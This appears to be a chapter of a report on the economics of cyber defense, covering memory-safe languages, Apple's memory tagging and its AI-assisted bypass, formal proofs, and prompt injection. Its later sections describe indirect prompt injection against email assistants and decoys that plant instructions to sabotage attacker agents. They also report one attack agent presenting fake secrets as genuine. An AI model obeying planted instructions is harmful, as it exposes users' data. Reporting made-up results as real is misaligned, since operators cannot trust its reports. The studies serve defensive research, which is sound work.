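The cancellation in Anderson's theorem also does not apply to prevention. A safer way of writing programs lowers K, the constant in the K/t failure rate that depends on the initial quality of the code, and attackers get no matching gain. If K falls from 10 to 1, an attacker targeting a program that has been tested for 10,000 hours needs 10,000 hours per flaw instead of 1,000. A tool that makes everyone's search ten times as efficient shortens both times, but the first is still ten times the second.

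### Do ordinary bugs predict vulnerabilities?

Most reliability work deals with ordinary bugs, such as crashes and wrong results. If the same carelessly written code also contained most of the vulnerabilities, fixing bugs would improve security with no extra work. Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan tested this in *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* (2015), using Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. They linked 374,686 bug-tracker entries and 703 vulnerabilities to the project's files. For each of five releases, they checked whether files with many bug fixes in the year before needed security fixes in the year after.

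Files that needed security fixes had more earlier bugs in every release, but the connection was weak. In one release, the buggiest 30% of files contained 60% of the later vulnerabilities, twice as many as a random choice would. Ranking files by bugs per line would have been little help to an auditor with time for only 20 files. The top 20 contained at most 1.4% of the vulnerabilities, while the best possible choice of 20 would have contained 12% on average. No file was in the top 20 for both bugs per line and vulnerabilities per line. Even crashes and other stability problems were poor predictors of vulnerabilities, though earlier security bugs and newly added features were better ones.

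Camilo and colleagues explain that an ordinary bug usually means a program does too little, while a vulnerability lets someone do too much. User complaints lead developers to ordinary bugs, but if a file server lets every employee read every document, its users get what they want and have no reason to report the flaw.

The study covers only the discovered vulnerabilities in one project. It measured prediction, so it can't rule out that fixing ordinary bugs also removes some vulnerabilities. But it gives little reason to expect that general quality work will find the flaws attackers want.

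More code review doesn't automatically help. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) studied the Chromium OS project and found that reviewers were more likely to catch a vulnerability when the review took longer and when the reviewer and the developer who wrote the code had often reviewed each other's work. They were less likely to catch one when a change touched many directories or when the reviewer had done many reviews.

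A system can be extremely reliable in normal use and still fail against an attacker. Suppose one input in a billion makes a program give up control of the machine. Ordinary users, whose inputs are more or less random, cause this failure once in a billion uses, but an attacker who knows the input can cause it every time. Engineers define reliability under specified operating conditions, and here the attacker chooses those conditions. Removing 99% of the faults that users encounter may therefore leave this one in place.

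Consistency can even help the attacker. If a program puts its data at the same memory addresses every time it runs, an exploit that works once will work on every copy. Operating systems therefore randomize the addresses. *Security Technology Arms Race 2021* (Dowd, 2021) lists randomization among the measures that impose a high, recurring cost on exploit developers. Dowd, then director of research at the defense contractor L3Harris Trenchant, spoke from experience on the offensive side.

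### Memory-safe languages

Programs written in C and C++ manage memory directly, and the languages don't stop them from using the wrong part of it. In a buffer overflow, a program might reserve 64 bytes for a name and then copy in 80. The last 16 overwrite the adjacent memory, which may record whether the user is an administrator. In a use-after-free, a program frees a piece of memory but keeps using it. If an attacker gets new data placed there, the program uses that data as if it were the original.

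Memory-safe languages rule out nearly all memory errors. Rust, which can replace C and C++ in operating systems, does most of its checking before the program runs. Its compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use a piece after giving it up. Where the compiler can't determine in advance whether an access will stay within bounds, it adds a check that stops the program if the access would go out of bounds.

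Android is the best-documented case. Google figures released around late 2024 show that its memory-safety vulnerabilities had fallen from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. The counts show that these flaws became much rarer, whereas a falling share alone could mean that other flaws became more common.

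Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, also reports that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. Its roughly five million lines of Rust have had one, or 0.2 per million, and Google caught it before release.

A rate estimated from one flaw is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval extends to 1.1 flaws per million lines, which would still be about 900 times lower than the rate in C and C++. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to search it. But flaws have stayed rare as the code has grown. Google (2022) reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities in about 1.5 million lines, and the next 3.5 million lines contained only the one flaw.

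Rust lets programmers mark sections as "unsafe" when they need to do something the compiler can't verify, such as controlling hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in such sections. If those lines were as flawed as C code, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that they contain far fewer because many of Rust's checks still apply, programmers keep these sections small and separate, and reviewers examine them more closely.

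The one flaw that Google caught was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in a program that reads images. Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, had placed forbidden zones around large blocks of memory. The overflow would have hit one of these zones and crashed the program instead of giving an attacker control.

Fewer flaws also make other defenses work better. Browsers and phones isolate their parts from one another, so an attacker typically needs a chain of flaws, with one for each barrier. Suppose there are three barriers, each with an average of μ flaws that the attacker can find, scattered independently. The chance that all three have at least one is

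(1 − e^(−μ))^3.

| Average findable flaws per barrier | Chance that one barrier has a flaw | Chance that all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | near 100% | near 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 1.7% |
| 0.03 | 3% | 0.003% |

The first tenfold reduction in flaws barely changes the attacker's chance of success, but the second cuts it by a factor of about 50. So finding and fixing a few more flaws in a program that has dozens may achieve little, while a change that removes 99% of them can block this route of attack.

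Vander Stoep reports that Google's programmers work faster in Rust, a memory-safe language, than in C++. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent 25% less time in review, and Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often. Many of the same developers wrote both, which makes the comparison fairer, but teams may choose Rust for new work and keep C++ for old components that are harder to change. If the savings are real, memory-safe code reduces defenders' work while also making attacks harder.

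Old code is the main limit. Google concentrates on new and heavily edited code because rewriting everything would take far longer, and it relies on people gradually finding and fixing the flaws in the rest. The AI-driven jump in discoveries shows that old code can contain many more flaws than past searches suggested, so code that hasn't been rewritten may remain dangerous for longer. Memory safety also doesn't prevent flaws such as a missing permission check or a badly designed password reset, and more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities are now unrelated to memory safety.

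### Apple's memory tags

Where old code has to stay, engineers can make its flaws harder to exploit. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes the most ambitious recent attempt, which arrived with the iPhone 17 in 2025 after five years of work. The system, known as MIE, combines several protections:

1. The memory allocators keep different types of data apart, so an attacker who corrupts one type has trouble reaching a useful piece of another. They can separate memory only in blocks of 16 kilobytes, which is too coarse to protect small neighboring pieces of the same type.
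2. For those small pieces, the allocator assigns secret tags and gives neighbors different ones. A request to use memory has to carry the matching tag, or the processor blocks it immediately. This stops an overflow into the next piece. The allocator also changes the tag when it reuses memory, so a leftover address from a use-after-free no longer matches.
3. Further measures keep the tags secret. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early, and this can leak information through tiny differences in timing. Apple designed its chips so that tags don't affect this early work.

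Tags in this family of processors have only 16 possible values, so a blind guess is right about one time in 16. An exploit that depends on three such guesses works about once in 4,096 tries, and a wrong guess crashes the program and leaves a record. MIE therefore makes failed attempts riskier for attackers and makes any method of learning the tags very valuable to them.

Apple's own attack team tested MIE from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild real exploit chains that spyware makers had used against iPhones, and Apple shows where MIE stopped six of them. An attacker can normally replace a memory flaw that no longer works with another one, but the team couldn't restore any chain that way because MIE had disabled the steps that followed. Some flaws survive, such as an overflow within a single piece of memory, where everything has the same tag, but Apple says these are very rare and seldom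 lead to a complete attack.

Disabling a whole technique makes more work for attackers than fixing one flaw. Dowd describes a new employee who looked for flaws in Chrome around 2013, found none for six months, and then found four in two weeks. The first exploit took two months, and each of the others took a week. When a mitigation makes a technique useless, attackers have to repeat the slow start-up work. Dowd also estimated that mitigations had made half of the bugs he had found in the previous several years unexploitable.

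Apple tested its own product, but some outside evidence supports its results. ElcomSoft reports in *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* that its phone data extraction software works on devices with older chips but fails on those with the A19 and M5, the generation that introduced MIE. ElcomSoft sells this software, so it has no reason to exaggerate the obstacle. Apple changed other protections too, so MIE may not be the only cause of the failure.

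In May 2026, the security firm Calif announced the first public exploit to corrupt the memory of the macOS kernel, the core of the Mac's operating system, on a machine with MIE. The exploit let someone who could already run programs on the Mac take full control of it. A researcher found the flaws it uses on April 25, and the team had a working exploit by May 1. Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the exploit. Calif says the model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, but that getting past MIE took human expertise.

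The two flaws described in Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* involved connecting to a malicious file server. One made the kernel reveal leftover contents of its memory, and the other made it treat a response as the wrong type of data. The exploit changed the kernel's data without adding any code. Knowing the flaws was not enough for a weaker attacker. In *Calif MIE, Part I*, a security researcher gave the same flaws to an agent running on Kimi K3, which had not produced a stable exploit after five days. This was a single experiment, and Kimi K3 is an open-weight model less capable than the best closed ones.

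Calif then demonstrated an attack on iPhones running iOS 27.0.1 in October 2026, according to MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert*. The attack began when the victim opened a PDF sent through a messaging app, and it kept working after a restart, which no public attack had done since iOS 9. AI again helped find the flaws. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that the attack also bypassed MIE and that Apple's next update fixed most of the flaws.

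In November, Calif broke into an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, which turns off some features and tightens protections for people at high risk, such as journalists and politicians. Rechsteiner (2026) explains in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* that the victim had to accept a PDF over AirDrop, and by default an iPhone accepts AirDrop files only from contacts. The phone opened the file in Apple's Preview app, where MIE is active only in Lockdown Mode. The attack survived an update to iOS 27.2, but it isn't known whether it can start on a phone that already has that version.

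These demonstrations prove that skilled teams can defeat MIE, but MIE may still add to the work they have to do. Calif employs leading experts, and according to Rechsteiner, it told an audience that it could use an unreleased OpenAI cyber model to create, within hours, attacks that require one click or none from the victim. If that is true, the best models may already have removed much of the extra work for those allowed to use them. The outcome for everyone else depends partly on how long developers can keep such models from attackers.

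Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. Apple said in March 2026 that it knew of no successful spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. Stefan Esser of Calif dismisses such statements as mostly marketing, and a company can't count attacks that nobody detects. In September, Apple patched a zero-day that attackers had used against selected iPhone owners, the second of its kind that year (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks*). Two known cases in nine months are consistent with either strong defenses or poor detection.

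Hardware protection also reaches people slowly. If owners replace a quarter of all phones each year, 42% still lack a new chip's protections after three years, and attackers can concentrate on those phones. *Researchers uncover new DarkSword spyware variant affecting unpatched iPhones* (Mendes, 2026) reports that in October a new variant of the DarkSword spyware was infecting phones without current patches. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) cites a security report in which criminals, not governments, accounted for most detections of such spyware. So MIE may protect people with new phones from tools that are becoming cheaper and more common, while people with old phones face more attackers.

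Chips can contain flaws of their own. *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips* (Mendes, 2026) describes a flaw in the code that starts an iPhone. The factory writes this code permanently into the chip, so Apple can't correct it on phones it has already sold.

MIE still compares well on cost with endlessly patching flaws. Calif guesses that Apple spent billions of dollars on it. If Apple spent $2 billion and 200 million people bought protected phones, the cost would be about $10 per buyer, while every spyware maker would have to rebuild its exploits.

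### What a proof covers

Testing can show that a program works on the inputs someone tried. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover all of them. Engineers write a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program should do, and then prove a claim of the form

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, f(x)) holds,

where f is the program, P is what it may assume about its input and Q is what it must guarantee about the result. For a program that reads images, Q might be that it never writes outside its own memory, however strange the file. Even a program that takes a single 64-bit number has too many inputs to test. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take 585 years.

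A separate program, the proof checker, examines every logical step of the proof. If it accepts the proof and the assumptions are true, no input can break the guarantee, so tools that search for such inputs no longer help attackers or defenders.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009, its developers completed a proof that about 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. The work took about 20 person-years, including building the tools, or one person-year for every 435 lines. At that rate, verifying Android's five million lines of Rust would take more than 11,000 person-years. That estimate is too high because later projects can reuse tools, but the amount of work involved explains why engineers reserved proofs for small, critical programs.

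AI changes the cost of writing proofs because even an unreliable model can produce a reliable proof. If a model proves a given step in only 20% of its attempts, 20 independent attempts have a 98.8% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and the checker discards the failures. Defenders usually need every decision to be right, but proof writing is one of the few defensive jobs where one success in k attempts is enough, so a high pass@k suffices.

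By late 2026, AI models could write long proofs that checkers accept. As a result, much of the work that once took specialists years now takes far less labor. AI has not reduced the work of specifying what to prove as much. Suppose a project needs two person-years to write the specification and ten to prove that the code meets it. If AI cuts the proof work to one person-year, the total falls only fourfold, from 12 person-years to three, and the specification accounts for two thirds of the remaining work.

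No checker can determine whether a specification expresses what people want. For example, a banking program may have a proof that transfers never change the total amount of money, yet let a customer take $100 from a neighbor's account by "sending" the neighbor minus $100. The proof is valid because the total is unchanged, but the engineers forgot to require that amounts be positive and that the account's owner approve the transfer. If the same AI model writes the code, the specification and the proof, it may make this omission in all three, and the checker will accept the result.

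A proof also rests on assumptions about everything beneath the program. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some hand-written low-level code worked correctly. A guarantee about where a program writes doesn't cover information leaked through processor timing, so Apple had to address that problem in the chip. Attackers can also use the list of assumptions to decide where to search for flaws.

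These limits are a reason to choose carefully what to verify. A company can't specify everything a browser should do, but it can specify that one part must not access another's memory. If the company proves that one of the three barriers in the earlier table is sound, flaws in the other two no longer give an attacker a complete chain.

### When AI writes more of the code

AI can add flaws faster than better methods remove them. The number of new flaws is the number of new lines of code multiplied by the flaws per line. If an AI assistant triples the amount of code a company writes and halves the flaws per line, the company still adds 50% more flaws than before.

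In 2025, Veracode, a company that sells tools for checking code, tested AI-written code by giving more than 100 models 80 programming tasks that each had a secure and an insecure solution. The code contained a known type of security flaw in 45% of cases. Newer and larger models wrote code that worked more often but was hardly more secure, which resembles the finding on Chromium that being good at making programs work doesn't make them secure.

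Veracode chose tasks that invited mistakes, so its result doesn't mean that 45% of all AI-written programs are vulnerable. The company also has a product to sell, and the models it tested are more than a year old. A fair comparison with human programmers would give them the same tasks. Still, the test identifies a kind of reliability that developers can train models for. Such training should favor defense, because attackers gain little when other people's code has fewer flaws.

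The choice of programming language may matter more than the choice of model. At Android's historical rates, another million lines of C or C++ would add about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities, while a million lines of Rust would add about one, even at the high estimate. Rust's compiler, like a proof checker, rejects many of a model's mistakes. But Google's record comes from experienced engineers who use unsafe sections sparingly, and a model that adds them whenever the compiler rejects its code would lose much of the benefit. Rust also doesn't prevent many of the flaws in Veracode's test, such as treating a visitor's text as a database command.

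Human review protects less well as the amount of code grows. The Chromium OS study found that reviewers missed more flaws when a change covered many directories, and an AI agent can easily produce many such changes. Companies that want more code without more flaws will need checks that can keep up, such as safer languages, automatic security tests and proofs for the most sensitive parts.

### When attackers take another route

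Dowd predicted in 2021 that exploitable memory flaws would become the exception, and that attackers would turn to weaknesses in cryptography, web software, network protocols and program logic. The shift has been slower than predicted. Five years later, Calif still called memory corruption the most common type of vulnerability everywhere, and Dowd admitted he had been making the same prediction since 2004. But in Android, where Google has gone furthest in preventing memory flaws, most vulnerabilities are now of other kinds.

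An attacker with several ways in will normally choose the cheapest, so the cost of an attack is

min(c_1, c_2, …, c_n),

where each c is the cost of one route. Suppose criminals could enter a company through a memory flaw for $400,000, through a logic error in its website for $150,000, or with an employee's stolen password for $10,000. If the company's suppliers make the memory flaw ten times as expensive to exploit, the attack still costs $10,000. Even perfectly verified software obeys someone who logs in with the right password.

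For a journalist who uses strong login protection, spyware that relies on memory flaws might cost an attacker $2 million, and the next cheapest route $5 million. Tripling the cost of the memory route to $6 million would make the attacker switch to the other route, so the cost of an attack would rise from $2 million to $5 million. The journalist would get most of the benefit of the hardening.

Forcing attackers onto another route can help even if they still get in. According to Dowd, an iPhone exploit in 2014 could run code in the kernel and retrieve all the data on the phone. By 2020, an exploit gave only restricted access to the kernel's memory, and attackers needed an additional flaw to get into other apps. Less powerful exploits are also harder to hide from security software that has greater privileges. Dowd therefore suggested that the old rule, that defenders must be right every time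 and attackers only once, might eventually be reversed.

That reversal is plausible for a new phone, where an attacker has to get through several strong barriers unnoticed. It is much less likely for the clinic with old software and shared passwords. The clinic will get safer languages and chips when it replaces its equipment, but until then it would gain more from a second login factor, because a stolen password is probably the easiest way in.

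## Resistance to manipulated inputs protects both sides' AI

Safer programming languages and chips keep an ordinary program from misusing its memory, but they don't stop an AI agent from obeying the wrong person. An AI assistant may treat a sentence in an email as an order, whereas a mail program treats the whole email as data.

Manipulated inputs can also mislead attackers' agents, and defenders have learned to exploit this with decoys. Training a model to resist manipulation protects a company's assistant, but it can also protect an agent sent to steal from the company.

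### Assistants that read untrusted text

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarize the day's email, and the assistant can also send messages. One email, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward confidential files to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the attacker gets the files without finding a software flaw or stealing a password.

This is the indirect form of prompt injection, in which the user is honest. In the direct form, the user is the attacker and tries to override the rules of the company that runs the assistant. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgentVisor* that agents often can't reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. Agents could often recognize planted instructions when asked about them directly, but still followed them during a task.

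One remedy is to train the model to keep to its user's task. This helps every product that uses the model, but it only lowers the chance of failure. If training cuts the success rate of planted messages from 5% to 0.5%, an attacker who sends 100 independent messages still has a 39% chance of at least one success, down from 99%.

A company can also limit what the agent may do. An assistant that can't send mail outside the company can't forward files to a stranger, however persuasive the planted text is, but it can't answer customers either. Planted text can still distort the summary, because the assistant needs to write summaries to do its job.

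AgentVisor, a system built by Ying and colleagues, is designed to make such limits more precise. Before the agent takes each action, a separate checker checks that the tool suits the assistant's role, that the action serves the user's request, and that details such as the recipient match what the user asked for. The checker receives the request and a short record of earlier steps, but not the email or web page, so text planted there cannot influence it directly. If an action fails the check, the agent receives the reason and one chance to correct it.

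In tests, Ying and colleagues cut the success rate of attacks to 0.65%, while the agents' performance on normal work fell by an average of 1.45%. Simpler defenses either let more attacks through or reduced normal performance more. The results below come from simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted text. The last column gives the success rate of the attack style that worked best on the undefended agent.

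| Defense | Normal tasks completed when nobody attacks | Success rate of that attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 45% |
| Adding a warning to the agent's instructions | 82.5% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 90% | 18% |
| Marking untrusted text as untrusted | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| A filter that stops the task when it detects an attack | 40% | 4% |

The other six attack styles succeeded only 2% to 4% of the time against the undefended agent. The average over all seven is 9%, but an attacker who tries them all will settle on the one that works 45% of the time. An average over known attacks can therefore make a system look much safer than it is. AgentVisor's own figure has a similar limit, because the tests used hand-written attacks of known types rather than text designed to get past its checker. The agent also carries out its corrected action without a second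 check.

Even a model that nobody could fool would run on ordinary software. Markovic reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. More than 1,500 of them became public in 2026, so the monthly number of newly public vulnerabilities was about four times as high that year as in 2025. Programmers also wrote more of this software and searched it with better tools, so the increase doesn't mean the software got worse.

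Half of the 2026 flaws are in frameworks for building agents, such as Flowise and Langflow. Attackers exploit the parts of these frameworks that run code, either through prompt injection or with a manipulated file that describes the agent's workflow. A more resistant model might stop the injection but not the file attack, which doesn't require manipulating a model. Another 212 flaws are in software that runs models and answers requests to them. Nearly a quarter of those come from interfaces that require no login or from servers that attackers can use to contact other machines. Companies can fix such problems with standard software security methods, and the fixes don't help attackers.

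### Detectors that have to resist disguise

Defenders also use machine learning to recognize malware and intruders. Attackers constantly try to fool these detectors, so robustness matters more here than in most uses of AI. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a CSET brief, Hoffman (2021) argues that making such systems more robust can make them less accurate.

Hoffman gives the example of a program that learns to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. Snow is a useful clue if most wolf photographs show it, but anyone can fool the program by adding snow to a picture of a husky. If the developer trains the program to ignore snow, the trick stops working, but the program also loses a clue that was often right. A malware detector may similarly rely on features that are common in harmless files and that an attacker can imitate.

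Suppose one detector catches 99% of ordinary malware but only 10% of malware that someone has disguised. A more robust one catches 95% and 70%. If x is the share of malware in disguise, the two miss

0.01(1 − x) + 0.90x and 0.05(1 − x) + 0.30x.

The robust detector misses fewer attacks once x exceeds about 6%. A company might measure x at 2% and reasonably choose the more accurate detector. But attackers who discover that disguises work against that detector will use them more, which can push x above 6% and make the robust detector the better choice.

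Defenders can reduce the tradeoff by combining tools. Some detectors learn only the signs of malicious files, so an attacker can't hide malware by adding harmless features. These detectors are less accurate overall, but Hoffman notes that Microsoft's antivirus service runs three of them alongside other defenses. Attackers also face more difficulty than laboratory tests suggest, because disguised malware still has to work and get past every other layer. The brief is from 2021 and describes training methods that had already reduced the loss of accuracy, so the tradeoff may be smaller now.

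Hoffman expects the tradeoff to hamper defenders more than attackers, because attackers often need a tool to work only once. That may be true of a single piece of malware, but it is less true of an agent that spends hours inside someone else's network, where the defender controls much of what the agent reads.

A more robust detector fairly clearly favors defense, because nobody can use it to break in. Attackers can still buy a commercial detector and test their malware on it in private, which they couldn't do with a detector that a company built for itself.

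### Turning the weakness on attackers

Defenders have long used honeypots, decoy computers or services with no legitimate use, so anyone who touches one is probably an intruder. Decoys also waste an intruder's time. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) report in *Rouxii* that, in one experiment, people were about 22% less likely to spot a real weakness when deception was present.

Decoys have a new use against AI attackers, because an agent reads whatever a decoy sends back and may obey it. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a system built on this idea. Mantis offers intruders an easy target, such as a file server with an insecure login or a web page with an obvious flaw. Once an agent exploits the decoy, Mantis replies with instructions that a person looking at the same screen wouldn't see. It waits for the exploit because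 that confirms the visitor is hostile, and because the researchers found agents easier to steer after they had made some progress.

Some of the planted instructions sent the agent into an endless series of pointless steps, which kept it from other targets and ran up the attacker's computing bill. Others led the agent to open its own machine to the defender. Mantis counted as successful only if the attack failed and the sabotage worked. By that measure, it succeeded more than 95% of the time against agents running on GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5. But breaking into an attacker's machine raises legal problems, and the machine may belong to an earlier victim.

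Those models are now two years old, and planted instructions are much less effective against newer ones. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of Mantis's three creators, found the technique unreliable against current leading models such as Claude Opus 5. A failed attempt also reveals the trap to the agent, which makes the whole decoy useless. Developers trained these models to resist prompt injection to protect ordinary users, but the same training also protects attackers who use them.

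### A decoy beside an open door

Newer decoys rely less on giving orders. Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, set up a website with one real flaw and a separate decoy page. An AI model wrote the decoy's replies to fit what the intruder had done so far. When an agent kept pursuing the decoy, the page displayed a false request for an API key, the secret code that gives a program access to a paid service. The aim was to get the agent to hand over its own key.

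Eight publicly available attack agents attacked the site, each using two different models with three attempts per model, for a total of 48 runs against each defense.

| Defense | Runs that reached the real data | Runs that gave up a key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | not applicable |
| A decoy with fixed replies | 44 | 0 |
| Changing replies, asking for the key after three exchanges | 43 | 5 |
| AgentTrap | 38 | 9 |

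AgentTrap lowered the attackers' success rate from 95.8% to 79.2%, so most attacks still succeeded in getting the data. All nine keys came from two of the eight agents, and six of the eight attacks that AgentTrap prevented were by the same two. The average is therefore a poor guide to how any particular attacker would do.

Three agents running on Claude models recognized the request as an attempt to steal a key and refused. Another, Strix, ran its tools in an isolated environment without access to the key, so it couldn't have revealed the key even if the model had complied. Attackers can thus protect their agents through the model they choose or how they set up the agent, just as a company can protect its assistant.

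The real flaw stayed open throughout, which limits how much a decoy next to it can help. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) measured how much a decoy adds once the defender has fixed the real flaw. The target was a mock database service with a debugging page that leaked a working key. In an exploratory test, an agent ignored the decoys placed elsewhere, took the leaked key and exported the records after six requests. Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the service, none with planted instructions, in 20 sessions each.

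| Version of the debugging page | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which the service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hands out a fake key that triggers an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak accounted for all the measurable prevention. The fake key's contribution was to identify the intruder and shut it out of the service for 15 minutes. Ghifiardi used small models that run on an ordinary computer and told them where to look, so a stronger agent might behave differently. But few studies of decoys include the condition in the middle row, and without it the fake key would have appeared to prevent all 20 thefts.

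Decoys depend on the assumption that legitimate users will rarely touch them, which holds for honest people but might not for AI agents. In another of Ghifiardi's exercises, an agent doing legitimate work already had the correct key, yet it took the fake one and lost its access. The more of a company's own work such agents do, the more false alarms its decoys could raise, so a short, reversible block is a better response than a permanent one. More reliable agents would help the defender here both by doing the work and by avoiding the decoys.

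### Moving the attacker to a copy

A defender can fix only the flaws it knows about. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested decoys as a defense when the flaw is still unknown. Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 read an application's source code without being told which flaw it had. The model then planned fake pages and credentials and listed the places an intruder would probably attack. Planning cost a little over $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application.

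During an attack, a simple program without AI watched each visitor. If a visitor used a fake credential, opened a decoy or sent an attack to one of the listed places, the program treated them as a confirmed intruder and sent all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application containing fake secrets.

One attacker was Claude Opus 4.8 itself. The other was ARTEX, an open-source attack framework running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ARTEX came out in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that state-linked and criminal groups are increasingly adopting multi-agent frameworks like it.

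| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised without defense | With decoys and an isolated copy | Exploit worked on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The last column shows that the defense often moved a working exploit instead of stopping it. The defense typically identified ARTEX within about six requests and half a minute. Only 22 of the 39 plans for the first set of tasks named the part of the application that contained the flaw. When a plan missed that part, ARTEX usually revealed itself by attacking something else first. An agent that went straight to the flaw might have got past the defense.

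These are large effects, though each pairing of task and defense had only one run. In ARTEX's first set, two of the 40 defended runs never started because of setup problems, and seven others didn't meet the researchers' rules for a valid test. Roh and colleagues didn't compare the method with blocking a confirmed intruder, which might protect the application just as well. Sending the intruder to a copy may have an advantage, because the defender can watch the exploit work there and learn which flaw to repair.

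The system is weakest at telling visitors apart. In the experiment, all of an attacker's requests arrived through one channel. On the internet, an intruder who changes identity would start again as an unknown visitor. A simulated honest visitor was never sent to the copy, but it only followed links and never logged in, searched or uploaded anything. If the system misjudged a real customer, that person could end up placing orders in the copy instead of the real shop.

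The two attackers also differed in how often they reported planted secrets as genuine. ARTEX did so in 30 of its 120 defended tasks, including 20 in which it had no working exploit. An operator would have paid for the attack and received a made-up password. Opus never submitted a fake secret in 80 defended runs, but the defense still cut its successes from 26 to five. The defense therefore seems to depend less on fooling the model than on detecting what the agent does, so it should lose less of its value as models become harder to fool.

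### Do suspicious agents stay away?

Suspicion helps attackers only if their agents act on it. In *Rouxii*, Pasquini and colleagues report that agents correctly identified common honeypots in 97% of cases when their instructions explained what to look for, and in 19% otherwise. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in a laboratory network of 12 real machines and eight decoys, where agents that acted on their suspicions could direct more of their effort to the real machines.

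Agents don't always act on what they recognize. In five of its reports, ARTEX called one item a decoy but presented another planted secret as real. Roh and colleagues also cite questionnaires in which models chose to pursue traps they had just identified. Ying and colleagues found a similar gap in ordinary assistants. Training models to act on what they recognize would fix the problem for office assistants and, in all likelihood, for attack agents too.

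An attacker's agent that avoids decoys can also skip a real server because it looks suspicious. In that case, the decoys have protected the server even though they caught no one.

Decoys can also gather information from agents that don't follow planted instructions. The traps in *Say Shibboleth* offer something useful to an intruder, such as login details for a company's servers, but first require it to fill in a form or write a short record of the planned change. Because each model has a recognizable way of writing, the researchers could pick the right model out of 15 candidates 90% of the time on average. They also identified the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, from four candidates in 92% of runs. Agents told to hide their identity gave false names, but their writing still helped identify them.

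Knowing which model an attacker used can help defenders link separate break-ins and test their protections against the tools attackers use, although it doesn't stop an attack. A model that writes the same way every time should be easier to recognize, so consistency may put the attacker at a disadvantage.

### Protections that stay with the defender

When developers train a model to resist manipulated inputs, everyone who uses the model gets that resistance, including attackers. Safeguards against misuse may keep some attackers from using the most resistant closed models, but anyone can use an open-weight model and benefit from its resistance. Whether a company gains overall depends on how it uses AI and how much it relies on decoys.

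Suppose criminals can steal a company's data in two ways. They can plant text for its AI assistant at $100 per attempt, and the assistant obeys one text in ten, so a success costs $1,000. Or they can send an attack agent into the network at $2,000 per attempt. Decoys stop half of these attempts and the rest succeed, so a success costs $4,000. A new model then makes both sides' agents ten times as hard to fool. The assistant now obeys one text in 100, which raises the cost of a success by the first route to $10,000. The decoys stop only 5% of intrusions, which lowers the cost by the second route to about $2,100. Criminals who choose the cheaper route therefore pay about $2,100 per success, up from $1,000.

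| Company | Cheapest attack before | If both sides adopt the new model | If only the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an assistant and decoys | $1,000 | $2,100 | $4,000 |
| Has an assistant but no decoys | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Has decoys but no assistant | $4,000 | $2,100 | $4,000 |

Resistance to manipulated inputs helps both companies that use an assistant, even when attackers get the same model, but it hurts the company that relied on decoys and had no assistant to protect. That loss is probably smaller in practice than in the example, because planted instructions no longer work reliably on the best models and newer decoys don't need them. Companies are also giving assistants access to more of their data, so more training against prompt injection probably favors defense now, though by less than the improvement in a company's own assistant would suggest.

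Limits on a particular assistant, by contrast, protect the defender without helping attackers. For example, a hospital can allow its assistant to send records only to three named clinics, or set an alarm that sounds when the assistant opens an unusual number of files. These measures work with any model, so the hospital keeps them when it changes suppliers.

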